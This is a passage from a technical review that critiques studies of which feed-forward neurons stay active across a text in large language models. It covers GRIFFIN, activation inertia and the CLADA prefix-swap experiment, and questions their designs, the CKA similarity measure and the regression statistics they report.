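Even if neurons responded only to the current token, texts with different words would have different top-$k$ sets. A set chosen from an article about football would also suit its summary, because the two share much of their vocabulary. So neither the low overlap between texts nor GRIFFIN's success is enough to show that the preceding context affects which neurons are active.

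Wang, Vahidian and colleagues (2024), in *CoreInfer*, gave a model news reports on business, sport, science and world affairs, and counted which neurons were most often among the most strongly activated in each report. Reports on the same topic had similar sets of these neurons, especially in deeper layers. But sports and business reports differ both in their words and in the context preceding each word, so this comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the current token from that of the context.

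The streaks are harder to explain by vocabulary. A streak that runs through a whole text includes words like "the", which occur in nearly every text. If the token alone determined the activations, a neuron that was strong at "the" in one text would be strong at "the" in all of them. Finding a neuron that is strong at almost every token of one text and weak throughout another would therefore be good evidence of a context effect. Dong and colleagues come close to showing this, but they don't follow individual neurons across texts.

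In another experiment, Wang and colleagues found the strongest neurons at each token of 50 sentences in layer 25 of OPT-6.7B, then mapped the tokens so that those with similar sets of neurons lie close together. The tokens clustered by sentence. If the current token alone determined these sets, every "the" would land at the same point whichever sentence it came from. This is probably better evidence for context than anything in the GRIFFIN study, although it is a map of only one layer, without a measured effect size.

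Neurons that activate strongly on every input would also produce streaks, without any context effect. They can't be the main source of the strongest streaks in most layers, because every sample's top-$k$ set would then include them and the sets would overlap heavily even for small $k$, which they don't. These neurons matter more when GRIFFIN keeps half the layer, which may be why a fixed set of neurons did so well on XSum.

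The normalisation divides all of a token's activations by the same number. This preserves their ranking, so it can't create a streak on its own, but it hides how large they are. Suppose a neuron has a relative activation of 0.1 at two tokens whose activation vectors have lengths 2 and 50. Its actual activations are 0.2 and 5, so with a threshold of 1 it is silent at the first token and active at the second. The score also ignores sign, so it doesn't change when a SwiGLU neuron goes from +5 to −5, even though the neuron's contribution to the output reverses. Flocking concerns relative strength, so it doesn't imply that the same neurons are silent throughout a text.

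Dong and colleagues also gave Gemma 7B a WikiText passage, the same passage with its tokens shuffled, and a sequence of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. In the layer they plotted, the streaks also appeared for the shuffled and random tokens, and were perhaps more consistent than for the original passage. Dong and colleagues suggest that something in real language makes activations vary more from token to token.

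The random sequence has no topic or grammar, and almost no repeated words, since Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 items and 512 random tokens would usually contain at most one repeat. Streaks therefore don't require any of these. But they could still come from neurons that are strongly active on all text, or on any nonsense text. Comparing the top-$k$ sets of two different random sequences would help test this. If the sets matched, the streaks would reflect something general about the model or about random text, and if they differed, the particular preceding tokens would be the likely cause.

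The streaks and the differences between texts may also have different causes. Shuffled and random inputs are relevant to the streaks, but they don't explain why two ordinary WikiText passages have such different sets.

### What a score for the whole sequence hides

A neuron can have a high score by being moderately active throughout a text or very active at a few tokens. In a text of 100 tokens, a neuron with a relative activation of 0.1 at every token scores 1, as does a neuron that reaches 0.5 at four tokens and is silent at the other 96. A neuron that reaches 0.9 at one token and is silent elsewhere scores only 0.9, so GRIFFIN would drop it before either of the others, even though it is by far the most active neuron in the layer at that token.

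Kim, Takashiro and colleagues (2026), in *Batch-wise Adaptive Pruning*, observed this pattern in models that write long chains of reasoning before they answer. Important neurons returned to high activation periodically, with a median gap of about 20 tokens. A neuron can thus belong to the sequence's set and still be weakly active at most positions.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sirius*, compared keeping one set of neurons for the whole answer, as GRIFFIN does, with choosing a new set at each token. On GSM8K, a test of school maths problems, Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 75.5% with all its neurons, 58.7% with a new set at each token and 38.6% with a fixed set. On MMLU, the fixed set did better than the changing one, scoring 55.6% against 53.0%. Neither method hurt performance on questions about a given passage. The maths result suggests that a fixed set misses neurons that matter at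 particular tokens, but the fixed method also removed more of the model's weights.

Summary scores can also make neurons look more stable than they are. When Wang and colleagues added 64 tokens to a text of 256, the set of most frequently active neurons changed by only 6%. But the original text made up four fifths of the longer one, so the added tokens could have activated quite different neurons without changing the totals much.

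### How well the prompt predicts later neurons

*GLASS* (Sattarifard, Lavasani and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct measurement. It compared a chosen half of the neurons in each layer of Llama 3 8B with the half that were strongest during decoding, when the model generates its answer. The Jaccard similarity averaged 0.527 for sets chosen using the prompt and 0.510 for a fixed set chosen using other texts. The compared halves therefore shared about 69% and 68% of their neurons, respectively, versus the 50% expected from random choice.

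Knowing the prompt was therefore hardly better than knowing which neurons the model uses in general. Combining both rankings raised the similarity to 0.604, or about 75% shared, so the prompt contained some information the general ranking lacked. The test may understate the prompt's value because Sattarifard and colleagues built their sequences by joining shorter documents, so the subject could change partway through.

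The GRIFFIN study also tested how reducing the model affects its output, using short prompts with long answers. Perplexity here measures how well the reduced model predicts the full model's answers, and lower is better.

| Half the neurons, chosen from | Gemma 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt | 3.70 | 5.25 | 5.01 |
| General use | 5.66 | 4.69 | 6.37 |
| Both | 3.40 | 4.03 | 4.49 |

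The prompt was a better guide than general use in Gemma and Mistral, but a worse one in Llama 3. Dong and colleagues had already found that GRIFFIN did better with longer prompts and worse with longer generated text.

Long reasoning is harder still, because a short question may lead to thousands of generated tokens. Three of GRIFFIN's creators tested the method on this kind of reasoning in *Scalable LLM Reasoning Acceleration with Low-rank Distillation* (Dong, Acun and colleagues, 2025). They removed half the neurons, but only in the first half of the layers, because pruning every layer did more damage. They used competition maths to test versions of Qwen trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

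| Model | MATH-500, full | MATH-500, GRIFFIN | AIME 2024, full | AIME 2024, GRIFFIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 79.4 | 42.0 | 30.0 | 2.5 |
| 7B | 90.2 | 80.6 | 47.5 | 21.7 |
| 14B | 92.8 | 89.8 | 63.3 | 32.5 |

Small errors build up over a long answer, so a loss of accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that the model needed different neurons later. A comparison with CATS suggests that GRIFFIN's fixed choice of neurons was a large part of the problem. CATS applies its threshold at each token, and at the same 50% sparsity the smallest model still scored 72.0 on MATH-500, even with sparsity applied to every layer. Kim and colleagues likewise found that GRIFFIN lost accuracy on reasoning tasks, while methods that choose neurons at each token did well when the model handled one problem at a time.

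Reselecting the neurons during the answer helps. With small trained layers added to compensate for the missing neurons, the 1.5B model scored 34.4 on AMC 2023, another maths competition, when it kept the neurons selected from the prompt throughout. Updating the selection every 1,024 tokens raised the score to 41.9, and updating it every 64 tokens raised it to 58.8, close to the full model's 60.8. Each update also ran the recent tokens through the full model and replaced their entries in the attention cache, so some of the gain may come from clearing accumulated errors.

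A fixed set of neurons also works less well when the subject changes. In *DART-ing Through the Drift*, Tyagi, Cen and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 prompts, averaging 35 tokens, that called for long answers across several fields. They compared each answer with the full model's using ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words two texts share in order. The score was 0.27 with a fixed set and 0.38 when the system chose new neurons after detecting a shift in the attention outputs. For summaries of long documents, about one update per 1,000 tokens was enough. This rate is consistent with a set that depends on the subject of the text, though it also depends on how sensitive the detector is.

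Even when the subject stays the same, the prompt can be a poor guide to which parts of the model matter later. *Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction* (2025) compares two pruned versions of a 7B model from the same DeepSeek-R1 family, one calibrated on prompts alone and the other using the model's own reasoning. On new maths problems, the prompt-only version stayed slightly closer to the full model during the question, but was further from it throughout the much longer answer. This pruning removes individual weights, so the result bears only indirectly on which neurons are active. Reasoning also uses different words from the question, so the difference could come from the tokens, the context or both.

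## Tokens read alone and in sequence: the activation inertia study

The GRIFFIN results left open whether the tokens of a text share active neurons because of their context or for some other reason. One way to find out is to run each token through the model by itself. If only the current token mattered, each token would activate the same neurons alone as it did in the text.

In *First Activations Matter*, Ma and colleagues compare which neurons are active when tokens are read alone and in sequence. They report that neurons active at one token tend to be active again at the following tokens, which they call activation inertia. They claim that within a sequence, this inertia affects which neurons are active more than the current token's meaning does. Despite the name, a feed-forward neuron has no memory from one position to the next.

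The study offers reasonable evidence that earlier tokens matter, but very little that they matter more than the current one.

### Heat maps of single tokens and sequences

Ma and colleagues took the first 16 tokens of an entry in XSum and drew two heat maps of neuron activations, with a row for each token and a column for each neuron. For one map they ran each token through the model separately, and for the other they ran all 16 together as a sentence. They then did the same with four random tokens. In both cases, the vertical streaks that mark neurons active at many tokens were clearer when they ran the tokens as a sequence.

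This design improves on GRIFFIN's in that both maps contain the same tokens, so shared vocabulary can't explain the difference between them. Neurons that are active on almost any input can't explain it either, because they would produce streaks in both maps. Such neurons are common. *PowerInfer* (2023) found that 26% of the feed-forward neurons in OPT-30B account for 80% of activations, and that much the same neurons are active across different tasks. If every neuron responded only to the current token, the two maps would be identical, so the difference is evidence that context, or at least position, matters.

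The size of the effect is unknown because Ma and colleagues don't measure the streaks. They also don't say which model and layer the maps come from. In a larger version with many samples, the streaks were again clearer for sequences, but Ma and colleagues don't describe the streaks in either map for sentence tokens as very pronounced. The maps show relative activations, so they don't show which neurons fell silent.

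Ma and colleagues found the clearest streaks in the random sequence and concluded that inertia has nothing to do with meaning. But their map of the random sequence has only four rows, while their map of the sentence has 16. If half the neurons were strongly active at each token by chance, one column in 16 would be dark in all four rows of the random map, but only one in 65,536 would be dark in all 16 rows of the sentence map. The random map could therefore look more streaked even if the model treated both inputs alike. This makes the four-token map weak evidence, though the finding may well be right, since Dong and colleagues saw streaks in much longer random sequences.

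The result for the tokens read alone is also puzzling. If no beginning-of-sequence marker came before it, each token was in the first position, where the middle layers of Llama models receive nearly the same input whatever the token is. In that case, the map of separate tokens should have had 16 nearly identical rows and therefore the strongest streaks, but Ma and colleagues saw the opposite.

The maps may come from a layer near the start or end of the network, where the first position is less unusual. A marker may have preceded each token, though Ma and colleagues don't say whether they used one. Or the model may have been Mistral 7B, one of the six in the paper, in which an ordinary first token doesn't trigger massive activations, according to *House of Cards* (2024). If there was a marker, the study compared a token with no real context to the same token with up to 15 others before it,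 which is close to the comparison needed to answer the question.

### Thirteen edited sentences

For a more controlled test, Ma and colleagues edited one sentence in various ways and compared the activation patterns of every pair of versions. This table gives the number of each version.

| Sentence | With "### Article:" in front | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Almost one million people visited the city | 1 and 8 | 3 |
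| Nearly one million people visited the city | 4 | 5 |
| Less than one million people visited the city | 6 | 7 |
| Almost one million people visited the restaurant | 9 | 10 |
| Almost one million people visited the planet | – | 11 |
| Almost one million tourists visited the restaurant | – | 12 |
| Almost one million aliens visited the planet | – | 13 |

Sentence 2 is sentence 1 with "Article:" added at the start. Sentences 1 and 8 are identical, so their similarity only marks the top of the scale. Ma and colleagues chose sentence 13 to mark the bottom.

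The most informative comparison is of sentence 1 with sentences 9 and 3. Sentence 9 has the same opening as sentence 1 but ends in "restaurant" instead of "city", while sentence 3 has the same last word but its opening lacks "### Article:". If sentence 1 is more similar to sentence 9 than to sentence 3, the opening had more influence than the last word.

Ma and colleagues report that sentences with the same opening were more similar. Sentences 4, 6 and 9, which keep "### Article:" and change something else, were all more similar to sentence 1 than to sentences 2 and 3. But this is not the informative comparison, because sentence 9 differs from sentence 1 only in its last word and from sentence 3 in both its last word and its opening. We would expect it to be closer to sentence 1 on almost any account of what drives the neurons.

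The same problem affects sentences 4 and 6. It also affects a second result, that sentences 1, 6, 8 and 9 were closer to sentence 4 than to sentence 5. These results suggest that removing the opening lowers similarity, but not that it lowers similarity more than changing the last word does.

Another of their observations is closer to a real test. They write that the "restaurant" sentence with the opening (9) was more similar to sentences 4, 6 and 8, but don't say which sentences it was less similar to. If they mean all the others, including the "restaurant" sentence without the opening (10), then two sentences with the same opening and different last words were more alike than two with the same last word and different openings, as the claim predicts. The heat map has a cell for every pair, including 1 with 9 and 1 with 3, but the paper gives no numbers and doesn't name the similarity measure.

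In one contrary result, sentences 10, 11 and 12 were more similar to sentence 13 than to any others, according to Ma and colleagues. Sentence 11, about people visiting the planet, is identical to sentence 10 except for its last word, which it shares with sentence 13. Sentence 13 has "aliens" instead of "people". If sentence 11 was more similar to sentence 13 than to sentence 10, the shared last word mattered more than the identical prefix.

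It is even harder to see why sentence 10 would be closest to 13, since those two differ in two words, while sentences 10 and 3 differ in only one. Ma and colleagues may have meant that 10, 11 and 12 were the sentences closest to 13, which would be unsurprising.

### Why the measured position matters

The paper doesn't specify whether the similarities compare activations at the last token, at some other token or averaged over the sentence, and that choice affects what the test can show.

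Averaging activations across each sentence's tokens would make sentences with the same opening similar almost automatically. Tokens can't attend to later ones, so changing only the last word leaves the activations at every earlier position unchanged. If "###", the colon and each word count as one token, sentences 1 and 9 have ten tokens each and identical activations at the first nine.

The average would favour the shared opening even in a model where context had no effect. Suppose that each distinct token always activated its own separate group of neurons, equally strongly. Sentences 1 and 9 share nine of their ten tokens, so the cosine similarity of their averages would be 9/10. Sentence 3 has seven tokens, all of which also occur in sentence 1, so the cosine for that pair would be

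$$\frac{7}{\sqrt{10 \times 7}} \approx 0.84$$

It would be better to measure at the last token, where changing "city" to "restaurant" would give a token effect and removing "### Article:" would come close to giving a context effect. But the removal also moves every remaining word three positions forward. In OPT, which adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding, the shift directly changes the neurons' input. Llama uses position only inside attention, so the shift should matter less there.

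Removing "### Article:" also makes "Almost" the first token, unless a marker comes before it. In the middle layers of a Llama model, its vector would then carry little information about which word it was, so deleting the three tokens might also remove some of the information about "Almost". Replacing them with three other tokens would have avoided both problems.

The test also has no pair of unrelated sentences as a baseline. Even sentence 13 shares five of its seven words with sentence 3. Because every version comes from one sentence, the result might not hold for other sentences.

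In 2026, Yang and colleagues reprinted the 13 sentences, the heat map and the same observations, alongside a much larger experiment of their own. Three researchers worked on both papers. The reprint still gives no position or numbers, so it doesn't count as a replication.

### The argument from heavy hitters

Ma and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for inertia, which starts from an idea in work on reducing the memory that models need for earlier tokens. In *H2O*, Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2023) added up the attention each token receives and found that a small set of tokens, which they call heavy hitters, gets a large share of it. When they masked the heavy hitters, the model's accuracy fell sharply.

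Let $S^*$ be a set of $k$ heavy hitters in a text, and let $\mathrm{supp}_\tau(\mathrm{Att}(x))$ be the set of positions to which token $x$ gives more than $\tau$ of its attention. Ma and colleagues assume that for every token $x$,

$$S^* \subset \mathrm{supp}_\tau(\mathrm{Att}(x)), \qquad \left|\mathrm{supp}_\tau(\mathrm{Att}(x)) \setminus S^*\right| \le \alpha k$$

In words, every token attends to all the heavy hitters and to at most $\alpha k$ other positions. For $n$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, it follows that

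$$S^* \subseteq \bigcap_{i} \mathrm{supp}_\tau(\mathrm{Att}(x_i)), \qquad \left|\bigcup_{i} \mathrm{supp}_\tau(\mathrm{Att}(x_i)) \setminus S^*\right| \le \alpha k n$$

All $n$ tokens therefore attend to the heavy hitters, which restates the assumption. Together, the tokens attend to at most $\alpha k n$ other positions. Ma and colleagues conclude that the heavy hitters largely determine the activation pattern.

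But all these sets contain positions in the text, and none contains neurons. The missing step is from attention weights to activations. For a single attention head, ignoring normalisation and bias, the pre-activation of neuron $i$ at position $t$ is

$$w_i \cdot u_t \;+\; \sum_{j \in S^*} A_{t,j}\,(w_i \cdot v_j) \;+\; \sum_{j \notin S^*} A_{t,j}\,(w_i \cdot v_j)$$

Here $w_i$ is the neuron's row of input weights, $u_t$ is the vector at position $t$ before this attention layer, $A_{t,j}$ is the attention weight on position $j$, and $v_j$ is the vector the head copies from that position.

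The argument is only about the attention weights $A_{t,j}$. For heavy hitters to cause inertia, their total contribution to the pre-activation would also have to be similar from one token to the next and large enough to decide whether the neuron is active. That contribution also depends on $w_i \cdot v_j$. Suppose a head gives 0.9 of its attention to a heavy hitter with $w_i \cdot v_j = 0.1$, and 0.1 to a token with $w_i \cdot v_j = 5$. The heavy hitter adds 0.09 to the pre-activation and the other token adds 0.5. If $w_i \cdot u_t$ is −2, a ReLU neuron stays silent even with both contributions.

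A large attention weight may not mean that a head copies much. Sun and colleagues found that attention sinks help the model adjust the output of its heads, and that they bias some heads towards nearby words.

If the main heavy hitter is the first token, it would tend to activate the same neurons in every text, because its vector hardly varies in the middle layers. This could produce streaks, but it couldn't explain why different texts have different active sets.

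### Whether meaning is irrelevant

Ma and colleagues also claim that inertia has nothing to do with the meaning of the current token. They argue that meaning doesn't determine which tokens become heavy hitters, citing *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024). That paper is about massive activations, which differ from heavy accumulated attention. In Llama 2 13B, massive activations occur only at the first token, whatever it is. Other models also have them at punctuation, and some at words with little meaning, such as "and" and "of".

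The conclusion doesn't follow even if the argument about heavy hitters is right. Meaning might play no part in selecting the influential earlier tokens, and the current token's meaning could still determine most of the active set.

Two months earlier, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2024) had used the same idea in *MOYU* to explain the stronger streaks in random word lists. They suggested that the earliest heavy hitters start the pattern, and that random lists strengthen it because they have a higher proportion of meaningful words than English sentences do. But the paper they cite found massive activations at words with little meaning, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation.

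*MOYU* also argues that active neurons can't be identified from the semantic similarity of inputs. *SparseInfer*, presented at ICML 2026, later contradicted this. It found that the neurons a model needs for a sentence are related to the sentence's meaning, and used this to predict which neurons to keep. This result is still compatible with a large context effect, because most of a sentence's meaning comes from words other than the current one.

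### Evidence from faster generation, and the missing ablation

Ma and colleagues developed a method based on inertia that works like GRIFFIN but sets a threshold for each layer, so the number of neurons used can vary. It made generation 18–25% faster, and at 50% sparsity it usually outperformed GRIFFIN. On XSum, for example, Llama 3 8B scored 29.47 with this method, 27.12 with GRIFFIN and 29.62 with all its neurons.

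Neither MOYU's performance nor GRIFFIN's is good evidence for inertia. *MOYU* treats GRIFFIN's success as confirmation that activation patterns persist into the generated text, but shared vocabulary could also explain that success.

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanism needs further investigation and that they used limited data. They also did not run an ablation, which would remove a suspected cause to see whether the effect disappears. *MOYU* suggests removing the first heavy hitter from a sentence and measuring how the model's performance changes. Measuring whether the active sets at later tokens change would be more direct, since performance could fall for other reasons.

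## Replacing the opening of a text: the CLADA experiment

In the test with 13 edited sentences, deleting words from the opening moved every later word to a new position. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem in a much larger experiment by replacing the opening of a long text with an equally long opening from another text. They left the rest unchanged and measured the activations more than 1,000 tokens later.

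Yang and colleagues use the experiment as part of their case for CLADA (Cognitive-Load-Aware Dynamic Activation), a method for skipping neurons during text generation. Their paper appeared as a preprint in February 2025 and in the Findings of EACL, a computational linguistics conference, in March 2026. They conclude that the prefix dominates activation patterns. Their design can detect an effect of the prefix, but it can't show that this effect is larger than the current token's. Their description of the measurements also conflicts with the numbers they report, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

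### Swapping the openings

Yang and colleagues used 2,000 news texts from XSum and 2,000 sequences of random tokens. They made the random sequences by shuffling XSum's vocabulary, while preserving the proportions of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech and the frequency of punctuation. Every sequence had 2,048 tokens. For two texts of the same type, A and B, the procedure was:

1. Choose a share of the text to replace: 25%, 30%, 35%, 40%, 45% or 50%.
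2. Replace that share of A, counted from the start, with the same number of tokens from the start of B. This gives a hybrid, A′, whose first 512 to 1,024 tokens come from B.
3. Run Llama 3 8B on A, B and A′, and record the activations in layer 15 at token 2,049.
4. Calculate how much closer the hybrid is to B than the original was:

$$\Delta_{\text{sim}} = \frac{\mathrm{sim}(A', B)}{\mathrm{sim}(A, B)} - 1$$

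If A and B have a similarity of 0.20, and A′ and B have a similarity of 0.25, the shift is 0.25. If the opening has no effect on the neurons at token 2,049, A and A′ have the same activations there and the shift is zero.

This test is demanding because at least 1,024 tokens of unchanged text separate the replaced opening from the measured token. The current sentence, the paragraph before it and usually the topic stay the same. The opening can affect token 2,049 only through attention, either directly or through later positions whose vectors it has altered.

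Models usually don't need text from that far back to predict the next word. *Short-Context Dominance* (2025) found that in 75–80% of sequences of 100 to 7,000 tokens, the last 32 to 96 tokens were enough for a model to predict the next token confidently and correctly. The text that Yang and colleagues replaced was more than ten times further back than that. Neurons could still carry information about it, since a model may keep track of things that the next word doesn't depend on.

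The more recent *Beyond the Opening* (2026) replaced even less text. It changed only the first token of a model's reasoning, for example from "Okay" to "To", and kept the rest of the first 50, 100, 150 or 200 tokens fixed. It then measured how much longer the model went on reasoning, and describes the first token's influence on length as persistent. Because the experiment measured the length of the text, it doesn't show which neurons changed.

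### Where the measured token and the long texts came from

The sequences have 2,048 tokens, so token 2,049 is the first one after them. If it was the next token of text A, it is the same in A and A′, and any difference between them is a context effect. If the model generated it, the new opening may have led the model to choose a different token, and the difference would then include a token effect. Yang and colleagues don't specify which they used. They chose this position because CLADA speeds up generation, so the tokens that matter are those after the 2,048-token prompt. This suggests that the model generated token 2,049.

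The length of the news texts, 2,048 tokens, is also puzzling. *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (Narayan, Cohen and Lapata, 2018), which introduced XSum, gives an average article length of 431 words. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) gives 567 tokens with GPT-2's tokenizer. Filling 2,048 tokens would take between three and four average articles, and Yang and colleagues don't explain how they reached that length.

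The CLADA experiment may have used unusually long articles, which would cause no problem. If it joined several articles, the replaced opening was often a complete article unrelated to the text around token 2,049. An effect from such an opening would be more surprising than an effect from earlier in the same article. If the experiment padded short articles with filler tokens, some replacements may have swapped filler for filler.

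### The effect of a longer shared opening

Yang and colleagues expected the hybrid to become steadily more similar to B as the shared opening grew. They tested this with a regression, which in simplified form is

$$\Delta_{ij} = a_i + \beta\,\ell_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $i$ is the pair of texts, $j$ is one of the six lengths, $\ell_{ij}$ is the length of the replaced opening, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the remaining error. Each pair has its own intercept $a_i$, so the coefficient $\beta$ depends only on how the shift changes with length within a pair. This is a sensible choice, because some pairs are more alike than others to begin with.

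The prefix coefficient $\beta$ was 4.12 for random sequences and 3.91 for news texts. They then added two measures of how predictable the text is, surprisal and entropy (defined below). The numbers in brackets appear to be t-statistics, which divide a coefficient by its standard error. Values beyond about ±2 usually count as statistically significant.

| Text and terms in the regression | Prefix length | Surprisal | Entropy | Adjusted $R^2$ |
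|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, prefix only | 4.12 (22.03) | – | – | 0.13 |
| Random, with surprisal | 4.05 (21.53) | −0.02 (−0.26) | – | 0.15 |
| Random, with both | 3.75 (19.22) | −0.09 (−0.14) | −0.36 (−4.38) | 0.17 |
| News, prefix only | 3.91 (20.16) | – | – | 0.12 |
| News, with surprisal | 4.03 (21.37) | −0.85 (−8.19) | – | 0.16 |
| News, with both | 3.69 (18.84) | −0.80 (−8.13) | −0.12 (−5.87) | 0.16 |

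Taken at face value, the prefix results are good evidence of a context effect. If the opening had no effect, the slope would be zero, and a t-statistic of 22 would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The effect also doesn't seem to require coherent text, since it is about as large for random tokens as for news.

It is much harder to say how large the effect is, because the papers don't give the unit of prefix length in the regression. For the coefficient of 4.12, the possibilities include:

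| Unit of prefix length | Increase in the shift from 512 to 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|
| One token | 2,109 |
| 1,000 tokens | 2.11 |
| Share of the text, from 0 to 1 | 1.03 |

The first would mean that similarity to B grew by more than 2,000 times its original value, which is hard to believe. The last would mean that it grew by about as much as the original similarity between A and B. If the shift is also in percent, the same coefficient would mean an increase of only 1%.

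The regressions have an adjusted $R^2$ of 0.12 to 0.17, so they leave more than 80% of the variation in the shift unexplained. Prefix length probably accounts for only part of the variation they do explain. Each regression has 12,000 observations, so if there are 2,000 pairs with an intercept each, about 10,000 degrees of freedom remain. With ordinary standard errors, a t-statistic of 22 then corresponds to about 5% of the variation within pairs.

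A positive slope doesn't establish that similarity rises at every step. The average shift at each of the six lengths would show whether it does, but the papers report only the slope. The slope would be the same whether the shift rose from 0 to 1 or from −0.6 to 0.4, and in the second case the shorter replacements would have made A less similar to B.

A longer replacement also ends closer to the measured token. A 512-token replacement ends 1,537 tokens before token 2,049, and a 1,024-token replacement ends 1,025 tokens before it. The larger effect could come from having more of B's text or from having it closer. Moving a replacement of fixed length through the text would separate these explanations.

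The experiment also lacks a third text, C, as a control. Stitching two texts together might push activations towards a generic pattern that slightly resembles every text, and this effect might be stronger when the two parts are closer in length. The hybrid would then become more similar to both B and C. A shift towards B alone would be better evidence that token 2,049 carries information from B's opening.

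### What centered kernel alignment measures

The experiment's main similarity measure is centered kernel alignment (CKA). Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proposed it in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* for comparing layers and networks. They arrange the activations in a matrix $X$, with a row for each of $n$ examples and a column for each neuron. A second matrix, $Y$, has the activations of another layer or network for the same examples.

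Before the comparison, they centre each column by subtracting the neuron's average over the examples. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) writes this step into the formula:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert \tilde X^\top \tilde Y \rVert_F^2}{\lVert \tilde X^\top \tilde X \rVert_F \, \lVert \tilde Y^\top \tilde Y \rVert_F}$$

Here $\tilde X$ and $\tilde Y$ are the centred matrices, and $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result runs from 0 to 1 and is high when pairs of examples that are similar according to $X$ are also similar according to $Y$. Because CKA compares relationships between examples, it needs several examples.

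The preprint by Yang and colleagues prints the formula without the centring. This may be only a matter of notation, since Kornblith and colleagues also leave it out of their formula after stating that the columns are already centred. But centring can affect how well the measure works. *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment* (2012), which the preprint cites for CKA, compared centred and uncentred versions as predictors of a learning method's accuracy. On one classification task, the uncentred version correlated negatively with accuracy, while a good measure should correlate strongly and positively.

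### What happens with a single token

Yang and colleagues apply CKA to one token from each text, so each matrix has only one example. Suppose that the activations are a single row, $x$ for one text and $y$ for the other. Then $X^\top Y$ is a table of every product $x_i y_j$, and

$$\lVert X^\top Y \rVert_F^2 = \sum_{i,j} x_i^2\, y_j^2 = \lVert x \rVert^2 \lVert y \rVert^2$$

By the same reasoning, $\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F = \lVert x \rVert^2$ and $\lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F = \lVert y \rVert^2$. The numerator and denominator are therefore equal, and the printed formula gives 1 for any two nonzero rows. Every shift would be $1/1 - 1 = 0$, so a regression would have no variation to explain. Centring doesn't help, because the mean of a single example is the example itself. Subtracting it leaves only zeros, and the formula becomes 0/0.

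Now suppose that the activations are a single column. $X^\top Y$ is then one number, the dot product $x \cdot y$, and the formula becomes

$$\frac{(x \cdot y)^2}{\lVert x \rVert^2 \lVert y \rVert^2} = \cos^2(x, y)$$

For example, let $x = (1, 2)$ and $y = (2, 1)$. They give $25/25 = 1$ as rows and $16/25 = 0.64$ as columns. The second value is the square of their cosine similarity, 0.8.

The paper describes the activations as a matrix of size $1 \times (4096 \times 14336)$, which suggests a single row. The size is odd because the layer has 14,336 neurons and should have one activation for each at a given token, but a matrix of this size has about 58.7 million entries. The other number, 4,096, is the length of the residual-stream vector. Yang and colleagues may have recorded what each neuron adds to each entry of that vector and then flattened the result into one row, but even then the formula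 would give 1.

This also affects their robustness check, in which they repeated the regressions with cosine similarity. The prefix coefficients hardly changed, from 4.12 to 4.22 for random sequences and from 3.91 to 3.94 for news, and they present this as evidence that the finding doesn't depend on the measure. If their CKA values were squared cosines, the check would have compared a measure with its own square, so the agreement would add very little evidence.

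However, squared cosines don't fit the reported numbers either. If the cosine shift is $\delta$, the shift in the squared cosine is

$$(1 + \delta)^2 - 1 = 2\delta + \delta^2$$

A cosine shift of 0.10 would become a CKA shift of 0.21. With positive shifts, the CKA coefficients should therefore be at least twice the cosine coefficients, but they are slightly smaller. Rescaling both outcomes to the same spread before the regression could hide most of this difference, though neither version of the paper mentions this.

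The released code may compute something other than the printed formula. The published version of the paper drops the formula, cites Kornblith and colleagues instead, and reports the same results. But standard CKA is hard to fit into this design, because using the 2,000 texts as examples would give one similarity for each prefix length, but the regression needs a separate value for every pair.

Using all the positions in a text as examples would give a value for every pair, but the identical activations in the shared opening would raise the similarity even without a context effect, as with averages over the 13 edited sentences. The heat maps that Yang and colleagues offer as visual evidence have this problem. They plot whole sequences and show that A′ looks more like B after the first 512 tokens are replaced, but those 512 rows necessarily match because A′ and B then share the same opening.

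Standard CKA also tends to be too high when there are many more neurons than examples. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, compared unrelated random matrices and found that CKA approached its maximum as they added columns. From an approximation they give, the value for two random matrices with $n$ examples and $p$ neurons each is about

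$$\frac{p}{p + n + 1}$$

With 14,336 neurons and 2,048 examples, this is 0.87. If unrelated texts already had that similarity, the shift could not exceed about 0.14, because CKA can't go above 1. Real neurons are correlated with one another, so the inflation would be smaller. A corrected version of CKA stayed near zero for random matrices in the same test. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) treats a corrected value near zero as chance-level agreement. Yang and colleagues don't mention a correction.

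### Errors in the regression tables

Yang and colleagues interpret the gap between 4.12 for random sequences and 3.91 for news as a sign that something in natural language interferes with the prefix's influence. They use it to motivate the second half of the study. But the gap is well within the range of chance. Dividing each coefficient by its t-statistic gives standard errors of about 0.187 and 0.194. If the two estimates are independent, the standard error of their difference is

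$$\sqrt{0.187^2 + 0.194^2} \approx 0.27$$

The difference of 0.21 is therefore about 0.8 standard errors. A gap at least this large would occur in more than 40% of such comparisons if the true coefficients were equal.

A more basic problem is that every regression also includes sequence length, which the paper's summary statistics give as 2,048 with a standard deviation of zero. A regression can't estimate the effect of something that never varies, because that effect would be indistinguishable from the intercept. Yet the tables report length coefficients between 10.14 and 13.90 for CKA, all marked as highly significant.

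Even if the label is wrong and the variable is really, for instance, the original length of the article, the pair's intercept would absorb it too, because it wouldn't vary between the six hybrids made from the same pair. Whatever the variable is, the regression in the tables can't be the one the paper describes.

The goodness-of-fit figures raise a similar question. With ordinary standard errors, adding a variable raises adjusted $R^2$ only if its t-statistic is above 1 or below −1. In the random sequences, surprisal had a t-statistic of −0.26, but adjusted $R^2$ rose from 0.13 to 0.15 when Yang and colleagues added it. The rule may not hold for standard errors that allow for correlated observations, but the paper doesn't report using them.

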